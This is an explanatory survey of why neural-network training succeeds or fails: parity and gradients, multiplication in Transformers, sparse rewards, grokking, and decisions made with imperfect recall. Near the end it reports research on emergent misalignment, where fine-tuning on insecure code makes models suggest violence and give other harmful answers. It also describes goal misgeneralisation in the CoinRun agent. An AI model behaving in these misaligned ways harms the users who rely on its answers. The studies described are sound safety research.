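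The same thing happens with simpler models, such as linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. Blanc and colleagues recount Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant's result that no efficient learner can always return an accurate classifier of this form unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm. The learning problem becomes easy if the weights can be any real numbers.

Hardness is therefore a stronger obstacle when it applies even to learners that may return any efficiently computable function. In cryptography, for example, a *pseudorandom function* is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. A moderately sized network can compute the function if its weights encode the key. But a learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could be used to distinguish them from coin flips, so no efficient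 training method can succeed, however large the network.

Functions that small networks compute can also be hard for any algorithm to learn. Goel and colleagues cite a proof by Roi Livni and co-authors that no efficient algorithm can learn all two-layer networks whose number of ReLUs grows with the input size, however slowly. The proof assumes that certain random problems are hard. Such results generally need cryptographic or average-case assumptions, because standard methods cannot derive them from P ≠ NP unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

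### Parity and uninformative gradients

Gradient descent can also fail on problems that other algorithms solve quickly. The best-known example is *parity*. Each input is a list of d random bits, and its label is 1 if the bits at certain relevant positions include an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. If positions 1 and 3 are relevant, for example, 101 has the label 1 and 100 has the label −1. The learner is given inputs and their labels, but not the relevant positions.

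Gaussian elimination solves this problem. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to determine the relevant positions. For d = 30, the calculation takes tens of thousands of operations.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs on random parities over d-bit inputs. Suitable weights exist, since about 3d/2 hidden neurons are enough to compute any parity. But training became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

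A short calculation explains the failure. Let p(x) be the network's prediction, h(x) the correct label and g(x) the derivative of p(x) with respect to one weight. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the derivative of the expected loss is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the last term depends on the target. There are 2ᵈ possible parities, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so they behave like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of E[h(x)g(x)] for all 2ᵈ targets add up to E[g(x)²]. Adding up over all the weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most

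G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of p. This holds for any differentiable model, so changing the architecture does not help unless it makes G exponentially large.

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has length at most about G/33,000. A gradient estimated from B random examples has sampling noise on the order of G/√B, so it takes about a billion examples to make the noise as small as that part. For d = 100, it would take about 10³⁰.

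With parity, the gradient at a typical starting point barely depends on which solution is correct. Replacing g with p in the calculation shows that the loss at given weights is also nearly the same for almost every target, so the solution resembles the hidden dip that makes global optimisation hard in the oracle model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found no sign that local minima or saddle points caused the failure. The bad local minima of small ReLU networks are a different problem, which training can sometimes avoid with a new random start or a few extra neurons.

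The calculation does not prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must fail, because it concerns gradients averaged over all inputs. SGD uses gradients from individual examples, which contain information about their labels. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The formal impossibility theorem therefore assumes that the algorithm receives the average gradient with a tiny error added.

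The failure is also consistent with the guarantees for wide networks, which cover only the training examples. Predictions for other inputs may be no better than guesses.

### Parities of a few bits

Gradient methods do learn parities that depend on only a few bits. In 2022 Boaz Barak and co-authors trained several kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n. The loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly like n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best possible for algorithms that rely only on noisy averages over the data.

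The number of candidate solutions grows similarly. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 sets of three relevant bits, about 16 million sets of six and about 10 billion sets of ten.

Barak and co-authors showed that SGD makes steady progress during the long plateau, rather than searching at random for the right bits. If the bits are written as 1 and −1, the label is the product of the k relevant ones. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of the label times bit i, taken over inputs that activate the neuron. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels out, leaving k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product has k + 1 bits, and its average is typically smaller by a factor of about n. The weights on relevant bits therefore grow slightly faster, long before the loss changes.

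The difference is hard to detect when k is large. The average for a relevant bit is typically about n^(−(k−1)/2), so distinguishing it from noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants, an input of n = 50 bits requires 2,500 examples for three relevant bits and about 300 million for six.

### Learning to multiply

Bad local optima and uninformative gradients can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Their main model had two layers with four attention heads each and was trained from scratch on 80,800 examples. It had to write the product one digit at a time, starting with the last.

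With standard training on questions and answers alone, the model got about 1 per cent of the products entirely right. It got about 81 per cent of the individual digits right, and this share did not improve between 13 and 60 passes through the data. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better.

Call the digits of the product c₀ to c₇, from last to first. The model quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. These middle digits depend on many products of input digits at once. In 8331 × 5015, for example, c₃ requires four such products and the carry from earlier columns:

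1·5 + 3·0 + 3·1 + 8·5 + 1 = 49.

The running sum is 49, so the digit is 9 and 4 carries over to the next column. This sum contains everything the model needs from the earlier columns.

Bai and colleagues found that the model failed to use this information. Changing an early input digit had too little effect on its predictions for the middle digits, and estimates of the running sums from its internal activations were inaccurate.

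A model of the same size got 99 per cent of the products right when trained with an added *auxiliary loss*, which penalised errors in predicting the running sum from the outputs of two attention heads. It learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last. The network could therefore represent a good solution that standard training had not found.

Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence is that the losses for the middle digits stopped falling even though these digits still produced gradients. This could also happen near a saddle point or on a plateau where the useful signal is small compared with the noise. Confirming a local optimum would require showing that no small change to the weights lowers the total loss, which they did not test. Adding the auxiliary loss does not distinguish these cases either, since it changes the objective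 and could help in all three.

Better training can also overcome the problem without an auxiliary loss. Bai and colleagues mention a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent on multiplication. In reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites work that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent. That work combined several changes, including more layers, a different order of output digits and a gradual move from short to long numbers.

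### Is the representation to blame?

Wei argues that multiplication seems to require distant digits to interact only because researchers write the numbers in a line. The alternative is a grid that contains the product of every pair of digits, which in binary is always 0 or 1. At every step, the entries move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up, and each cell passes carries to its neighbour, so every operation involves only adjacent cells.

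A *neural cellular automaton*, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers, each more than 1,200 decimal digits long.

The result shows that a suitable representation can make multiplication very easy to learn. But it does not show that representation caused the earlier failure, because Wei also changed the training. The grid contains all the products of digit pairs, and the training data give the correct next state for every step, whereas Bai and colleagues' standard model had to learn the whole procedure from final answers.

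The grid alone was not enough either. Wei trained five other models on it, including Transformers, and all predicted single steps perfectly. But when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to larger grids, their accuracy fell to zero.

### Intermediate steps as a remedy

Training on written intermediate steps can help without a new representation or architecture. Bai and colleagues also trained their two-layer model on examples that included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, they removed a few more symbols of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model multiplied four-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy without writing out the working.

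Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had tested a similar idea with images. Each input was k pictures, each showing one line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. One network trained for 20,000 steps on this label alone. Another trained for 2,500 steps on both the label and the slope of each line, and it learned much faster. When k was large enough, the first network made no progress.

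Parity shows why intermediate steps work. Suppose the training data include the running parity after each relevant bit. The first step then combines only two bits, so for d = 30 there are 435 possible pairs instead of about a billion parities. Each later step combines the previous result with one more bit. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that such supervision can make parity efficiently learnable for a neural network that cannot learn it from final answers alone.

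Wei regards written steps as a partial remedy because they give a Transformer more time to compute but still leave the numbers in a line. According to Wei, such methods have typically extended multiplication only to numbers two or three times as long as those in training. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, written steps were a complete remedy, but only for numbers of a fixed length.

A model can be trained on written steps only if someone knows those steps. When only the final answer can be checked, the model has to find the steps itself.

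### Rare rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As in the policy-gradient example with two actions, the gradient is usually tiny when the probability of success, p, is tiny.

In practice, training estimates this gradient from samples. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the first success takes a million attempts on average. A common method compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the group fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of 64, about one group in 16,000 would contain a success.

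The first success takes the most attempts. If learning from each success doubled p, the second would take about half a million attempts, the third a quarter of a million, and so on, for a total of about two million including the first. A model trained on parity has no comparable first success to learn from, because a single correct guess of the label gives almost no information about which bits are relevant.

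Partial rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a solution. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1/10. It gets all six right about once in a million attempts. If a program can check each step and let the model continue from a correct one, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 60 in total.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the model's own samples?

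This arithmetic suggests that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens solutions a model already finds occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and co-authors tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many, often hundreds.

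Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of two problems with probability 0.01 per attempt. On average, it solves 1 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 92 per cent with 256. If training raises one probability to 0.9 and lowers the other to zero, the model solves 45 per cent with one attempt but only 50 per cent with 256.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63 per cent of the time. But Yue and co-authors found the same pattern in programming, where passing the tests by chance is much harder.

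Aayush Karan and Yilun Du provided further evidence in 2025 by changing only how they sampled answers from the original models. Their method requires no training and favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. On several mathematics, programming and science tests, its results came close to those of reinforcement learning and sometimes exceeded them. Much of the gain from training was therefore already available in the original models.

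Other experiments found abilities that sampling from the original model did not reveal. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and co-authors trained a model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. In the same year, Yiyou Sun and co-authors built families of programming problems on which the original model failed every time. They rewarded partial success to get training started. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent on some families.

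A model that fails in a limited number of attempts may still have some chance of solving the problem. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, it has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. Language models give almost every possible text some probability, so in principle they could write almost any correct solution. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when sampling would take far too long to find it. Yue's results suggest that standard training often doesn't, while Sun's show that it can if partial rewards lead towards the solution.

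In 2026 Yuxiao Qu and co-authors studied problems that a model almost never solves. Encouraging more varied attempts did not fix this, and adding easier problems to the training could slow progress on the hard ones. Giving the model the beginning of a correct solution, written by a person or another source, and rewarding it for finishing did help. The model also got better at solving the same problems without the hint.

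## Which of many low-loss solutions training reaches

Large networks can often fit their training data in many different ways, and sufficiently wide ones provably can. Once training finds such a fit, the training loss is at or near its global minimum, but the network's behaviour on new inputs can still depend on which fit it found.

Even in a model with two weights, the starting point can determine which zero-loss solution training reaches and what the model predicts on new inputs. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every training example. All weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fit the data perfectly. The squared loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. Yet for the new input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1, the model predicts w₁, which could be any number. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so from (0, 0) it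 ends at (½, ½) and the model predicts ½. From (1, −1) it ends at (1.5, −0.5) and the model predicts 1.5.

In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found a similar spread in a real language model. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. But on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

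### Low-loss paths between solutions

Separately trained networks can lie in the same connected region of low loss, a property called *mode connectivity*. In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found that the loss usually rises along the straight line between two trained networks but stays low along a suitable curve. Garipov's group could often use a path with a single bend. They kept the two networks fixed and trained the position of the bend to minimise the average loss along the path.

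In the earlier example F(w) = w₁w₂ with the target 1, a curve of perfect fits joins (2, ½) to (½, 2). The point (−2, −½) also fits perfectly, but no low-loss path connects it to that curve, because w₁ would have to pass through zero, where the loss is ½.

A second hidden neuron removes this barrier. The model is then w₁w₂ + w₃w₄, and the prediction can stay at 1 while the first neuron's weights shrink to zero and the second's grow. The first neuron's weights can then grow back with both signs reversed as the second's shrink, with the prediction still at 1. Extra neurons can therefore connect solutions that are isolated in a smaller network.

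Solutions joined by a curved low-loss path may still behave differently. In 2022 Jeevesh Juneja and co-authors found that text classifiers trained on the same task fell into groups. The loss stayed low along straight lines between classifiers in the same group but rose along lines between groups. Among classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one group relied on words the two sentences shared, while another relied more on sentence structure.

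### Curvature during language-model training

The usual measure of curvature is *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient descent with step size η (the *learning rate* in machine learning) becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds about 2/η. In small networks trained at a constant learning rate, sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value.

Measuring sharpness in large models takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a substitute that takes less. They search for the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The substitute, *critical sharpness*, is 2 divided by this rate.

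OLMo-2 7B is an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it on four trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then on 50 billion tokens of selected text. Critical sharpness, measured on saved versions of the model, dropped quickly at first, then rose throughout the rest of both stages.

Critical sharpness can be low even when the loss is very sharp in one direction. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient along each eigenvector. If an eigenvalue of 100 gets 1 per cent of the weight and eigenvalues of 1 get the rest, the average is about 2.

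In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed the largest eigenvalues directly, mainly for models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Sharpness was very high after the first update and then fell, which helps explain why developers start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually. When Zhou and colleagues shortened this warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. They also found the early fall in sharpness in models with up to 530 million parameters.

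The later rise in OLMo-2's curvature is consistent with these results. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, but OLMo-2's kept falling after the warm-up, and a lower learning rate allows training to remain stable in sharper regions. The curvature at the end of training therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as the task.

### The river valley

Some developers keep the learning rate high for most of training and lower it only near the end. The loss falls slowly for a long time, then drops quickly once the rate comes down. Kaiyue Wen and co-authors explained this pattern in a 2025 paper by comparing the loss surface to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping river bed. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream, but noise in the gradients keeps pushing them up the sides. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle near the river.

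For example, let the loss be 50v² − 0.1u, where u is the position along the river and v the distance from it. Suppose the gradient across the valley has random errors with a standard deviation of 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps along the river lower the loss by 1, but movement up and down the valley's sides adds 0.5 on average. With a rate of 0.001, progress along the river lowers the loss by only 0.1, and the sideways movement adds 0.03. Switching from the high rate to the low one at the end removes almost all of the extra 0.5 within 30 steps, which leaves the loss about 0.97 below its starting level on the river, compared with 0.07 for the low rate alone.

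Larger batches of training examples also reduce noise. Zhou and colleagues found that raising the batch size 16-fold had almost the same effect on the loss curve as cutting the learning rate 16-fold. Starting with batches of 0.49 million tokens and increasing them in stages to 7.8 million gave nearly the same final loss as using 7.8 million throughout, but used about a quarter of the data.

Noise can also affect which minimum training reaches. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. In their simplified theory, the probability of being near a minimum with loss L and Hessian H is proportional to

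e^(−L/τ)/√(det H),

where the noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Take two minima in one dimension, one with loss 0 and curvature 100, the other with loss 0.01 and curvature 1. At τ = 0.01, the wider minimum is 3.7 times as likely. At τ = 0.001, the deeper one is about 2,200 times as likely.

This formula assumes tiny steps and enough training time that the starting point no longer matters. It also requires positive curvature in every direction, so it does not cover minima that form a curve, as in the example w₁w₂ = 1.

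### What plots and curvature can miss

Researchers often illustrate a loss surface by plotting the loss as the weights vary in two directions. For a model with a million weights, such a plot shows only two of a million dimensions. The curvature along a random direction is usually close to the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If 1,000 of the eigenvalues are −1 and the other 999,000 are 0.01, the average is about 0.009. Almost every random slice then looks like a shallow bowl, although the point is a saddle where the loss curves downward in a thousand independent directions.

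A plot also cannot show that two solutions lie in separate valleys, because a low-loss path between them may run outside the plotted plane. A plot of the training loss does not show how the model behaves on new inputs.

Curvature is also an unreliable guide to how well a network generalises. An old hypothesis holds that networks in flatter regions generalise better, but Kalra and colleagues note that experiments have produced mixed results. One difficulty is that the loss can have different curvatures at two sets of weights that compute the same function. In the model w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions for every x. With a single training example at x = 1 and the target 1, the sharpness is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

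### Grokking

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new inputs long after a network has fitted its training data. A standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the 53 numbers from 0 to 52, the sum 40 + 20 is 7. The network trains on only some of the 2,809 possible pairs. It can memorise the answers for those pairs or learn a rule that also works for the rest.

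In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small Transformer that had grokked modular addition represented numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. Both this rule and memorisation can bring the training loss close to zero, so grokking is a move between solutions that fit the data, not an escape from a bad local minimum. Noise or *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights at every step, can drive the move. If the objective includes a penalty on large weights, the two solutions may have different objective values even though they fit the data equally well.

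*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) compares low-loss solutions using the *local learning coefficient* λ, which measures how quickly the volume of the set of nearly optimal weights around a minimum shrinks as the permitted extra loss ε decreases. This volume is proportional to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor.

With two weights x and y, the loss x² + y² is at most ε on a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss x² is at most ε on a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 but the strip's by only 100. A low λ means many nearby weights fit almost equally well. Unlike curvature, λ does not depend on how the weights are scaled. In the model w₁w₂x, it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

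The coefficient λ comes from Bayesian statistics, where the *posterior* is the probability distribution over weights after accounting for the data. For solutions with equal training loss, the posterior probability of the region around each scales roughly like n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by 2 is about a million times as probable, other things being equal.

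Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They estimated λ from the training data alone. After the networks fitted this data, λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply. The average curvature also rose and then fell during grokking, but it later rose again while λ continued to fall.

They also derived formulas for λ, but these do not prove that the generalising solution has the lower coefficient. For this network, the memorisation formula, which treats the first layer as frozen, gives at most about 27,000. The generalisation formula gives about 81,000, and falls below 27,000 only if the network effectively uses fewer than about a third of its neurons. The evidence for a move to a lower coefficient therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

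Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes a Bayesian posterior, not gradient descent. The theory identifies regions with high posterior probability but does not show whether training will reach them or how long that would take.

### The coin at the end of the level

The choice between solutions matters most when they lead to different actions. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach a different outcome from the one rewarded in training.

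Lauro Langosco and co-authors demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning on many randomly generated levels, rewarding it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so collecting it and running to the end earned the same reward.

They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided obstacles and monsters, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often.

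A small difference in reward can separate the two policies. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and an agent that always runs to the end misses half of the randomly placed coins. If 2 per cent of the training levels have such coins, this agent earns 9.9 points on average instead of 10. Without such levels, both policies earn 10, so the reward does not favour either.

The CoinRun agent fails because the reward does not fully determine the wanted behaviour, so even an algorithm that always finds a global maximum could return the policy that runs past the coin. The failure in the multiplication experiments is different. Training did not reach a low loss there even though suitable weights existed, and a better training method can help with that.

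When a trained model behaves wrongly, comparing its training loss with the lowest achievable loss helps to identify the cause. A large gap means that training has not minimised the loss. If the gap is small, the objective or the data must change. The comparison is difficult for language models because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples can also have more than one outcome. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappears if the training examples present the same code as material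 for a security course.

A model could fit such data by behaving badly only in the training domain or by behaving badly in general. Anna Soligo and co-authors found the narrow solution by penalising changes to the model's answers in other domains. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model, and more stable, with the loss rising less when the solution was disturbed. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the same work found that the broad solution also has more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text.

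Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to be enough to reach the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using schedules that included repeated increases in the learning rate. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better outside financial advice at a similar or lower training loss. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

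Adding other data works better. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in as little as 5 per cent selected safe examples greatly reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned the harmful task. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that none of the methods tested in that line of work kept the misalignment perfectly narrow.

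Researchers disagree about why the broad solution is so easy to reach. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that appeared to represent such a persona. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

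Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect depends more on the training data. Across 12 model-dataset combinations, models gave more harmful answers to questions whose internal representations were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format, such as by rewriting medical advice as code with the same content, roughly halved the effect on average.

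Their results also suggest that there may not be a single broad solution. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77 after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but only −0.04 after training on bad medical advice and insecure code. Soligo's comparison of narrow and broad solutions may therefore not apply to every kind of harmful data.

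In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and compared the results with a standard eight-question test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on that test, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour, on a scale that adjusts for how much worse the original model could have become. Training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the standard test but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training can therefore reach a solution that looks narrow on a short test but changes behaviour more broadly.

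## Decisions made with limited memory

If an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, an algorithm can find the agent's best plan for a given decision tree in polynomial time. If the agent forgets some of this, its expected utility can be any polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, and finding the best plan is NP-hard. Game theorists and philosophers have proposed weaker standards for a good plan, and one of them is equivalent to the KKT condition.

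### The absentminded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known example in 1997. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. Driving past both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether there was another before it.

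Game theorists call a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart an *information set*. Both exits belong to the same one, so the driver must continue with the same probability p at each. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and misses both exits with probability p², so the expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The only local maximum is at p = 2/3, with a value of 4/3, so it is also the global maximum. The best plan is to randomise, since always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1. An agent with perfect memory never needs to randomise.

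Memory would raise the driver's utility from 4/3 to 4. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that the gain from perfect memory can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the road has ten identical exits and only the last is worth anything, the best plan is to continue with probability 0.9 at each exit, and the driver gets home only about 4 per cent of the time.

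### How forgetting produces polynomials

If an agent has perfect memory, an algorithm can plan its actions by working backwards from the end of the tree. All points in an information set share the same record of the agent's past actions, so their relative likelihood depends only on chance. The best final action therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the plan, and the algorithm can fix it before moving on to the one before it. This method fails for the absent-minded driver, because the likelihood of being at the second exit depends on the probability of continuing, which the driver is trying to choose.

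The probability of any path through the tree is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the fixed probabilities of chance events. Expected utility is the sum of these products weighted by payoffs, so it is a polynomial in the action probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that, conversely, every polynomial is the expected utility of some game with a forgetful agent.

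The construction works for the quartic x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x, with x between 0 and 1. Minimising it means maximising 2x² − x⁴ − 0.3x. One of these three terms is chosen at random, each with probability 1/3. The agent then answers the same yes-or-no question twice for 2x², four times for −x⁴ or once for −0.3x, without knowing which term was chosen or how often it has already answered. If it says yes every time, it gets three times the term's coefficient, which is 6, −3 or −0.9 respectively. Otherwise it gets nothing.

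If x is the probability of saying yes, the expected utility is 2x² − x⁴ − 0.3x. Always saying no gives 0 and is a local maximum, because the term −0.3x dominates when x is small. The global maximum, at x ≈ 0.96, gives about 0.71. This problem therefore has a gap between a local and the global maximum, even though the agent has only one probability to choose.

### Three standards for a good plan

Tewolde and colleagues use another small game to compare three standards. The agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again, without remembering the first time. After R it chooses X or Y, without knowing whether it had chosen L before. The path L, R, X pays 5 and the path R, Y pays 1. All other paths pay nothing. If each letter also stands for the probability of that action, the expected utility is

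5·L·R·X + R·Y.

The standards differ in which changes of plan they consider:

- A plan is *best in advance* if no other plan has a higher expected utility at the start of the game. This is a global optimum.
- A plan is an *evidential equilibrium* if the agent cannot gain by changing its action probabilities at one information set, assuming it makes the same change on every visit to that set. This follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence of what the agent does in identical situations.
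- A plan is a *causal equilibrium* if the agent cannot gain by acting differently on the current visit alone, while keeping to the plan on all others. This follows causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice itself brings about.

The plan of choosing C, and choosing X if that option comes up, pays nothing, but it is a causal equilibrium because no single departure from it pays more. A single L leads to a second choice, where the agent picks C, and a single R leads to X, which pays nothing without an earlier L. The agent must depart from the plan twice to earn 5, first with L and then with R. An agent that applies evidential reasoning considers both departures together, so it can switch to choosing L and R with probability ½ each, for an expected payoff of 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4.

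The plan (R, Y) yields a payoff of 1 and is an evidential equilibrium. As long as the agent chooses Y, only R yields a payoff, and as long as it always chooses R, only Y does. To reach a payoff of 5/4, the agent must change its choices at both information sets at once.

| Plan | Expected utility | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium | Best in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, X | 0 | yes | no | no |
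| R, Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| L or R with probability ½ each, X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

In general, every plan that is best in advance is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one.

R, Y is also a local optimum, but local optima and evidential equilibria are different. In the quartic game, always saying no is a local optimum but not an evidential equilibrium, because the agent could do better by changing x from 0 to 0.96 in a single move. Conversely, suppose an agent answers two different yes-or-no questions, forgets its first answer before the second, and gets 1 if the answers match. Answering both at random is an evidential equilibrium worth ½, since changing one probability alone makes no difference. But it is a saddle point, not a local optimum, because saying yes with probability 0.6 both times gives 0.52.

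### Beliefs about where one is

To compare actions at an information set, an agent needs a probability for each position in the set it could be at. Each equilibrium has its own rule for assigning these probabilities.

Causal equilibria use *generalised thirding*, in which the probability of being at a decision point is the chance of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to the whole set. Evidential equilibria use *generalised double halving*, which assigns probabilities to complete paths. Each path that passes through the set gets its ordinary probability divided by the chance of reaching the set at least once, regardless of how many times the path visits the set.

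The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and the sleeper never remembers an earlier waking. On waking, a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to the outcome with one waking, and a halver assigns 1/2.

For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, the expected number of exits reached is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. Under thirding, the driver is therefore at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Exiting now has an expected value of (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, if the driver follows the plan at the second, and 1 at the second exit, so its expected value is also 8/5. The driver therefore has no reason to abandon the best plan. A driver who thought the two exits equally likely would value exiting at 2 and continuing at 1.5, and so would abandon the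 plan.

### Why causal equilibria are KKT points

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a plan is a causal equilibrium exactly when it is a KKT point of the expected utility U. In outline:

1. Suppose the agent slightly raises the probability of action a at one information set. This affects every visit to the set. But the chance that the change alters the agent's action on two visits is of second order, so only single changes matter for the derivative.
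2. The derivative of U with respect to this probability is therefore a sum over the decision points in the set. Each point contributes the chance of reaching it, multiplied by the expected utility of taking a there once and following the plan afterwards.
3. Dividing this sum by the expected number of visits gives the value of a under causal reasoning with thirding.
4. The probabilities at each information set are nonnegative and add up to 1. Under these constraints, a KKT point is a plan in which every action with positive probability has the largest derivative in its set. By step 3, such an action also has the highest causal value, which is the equilibrium condition.

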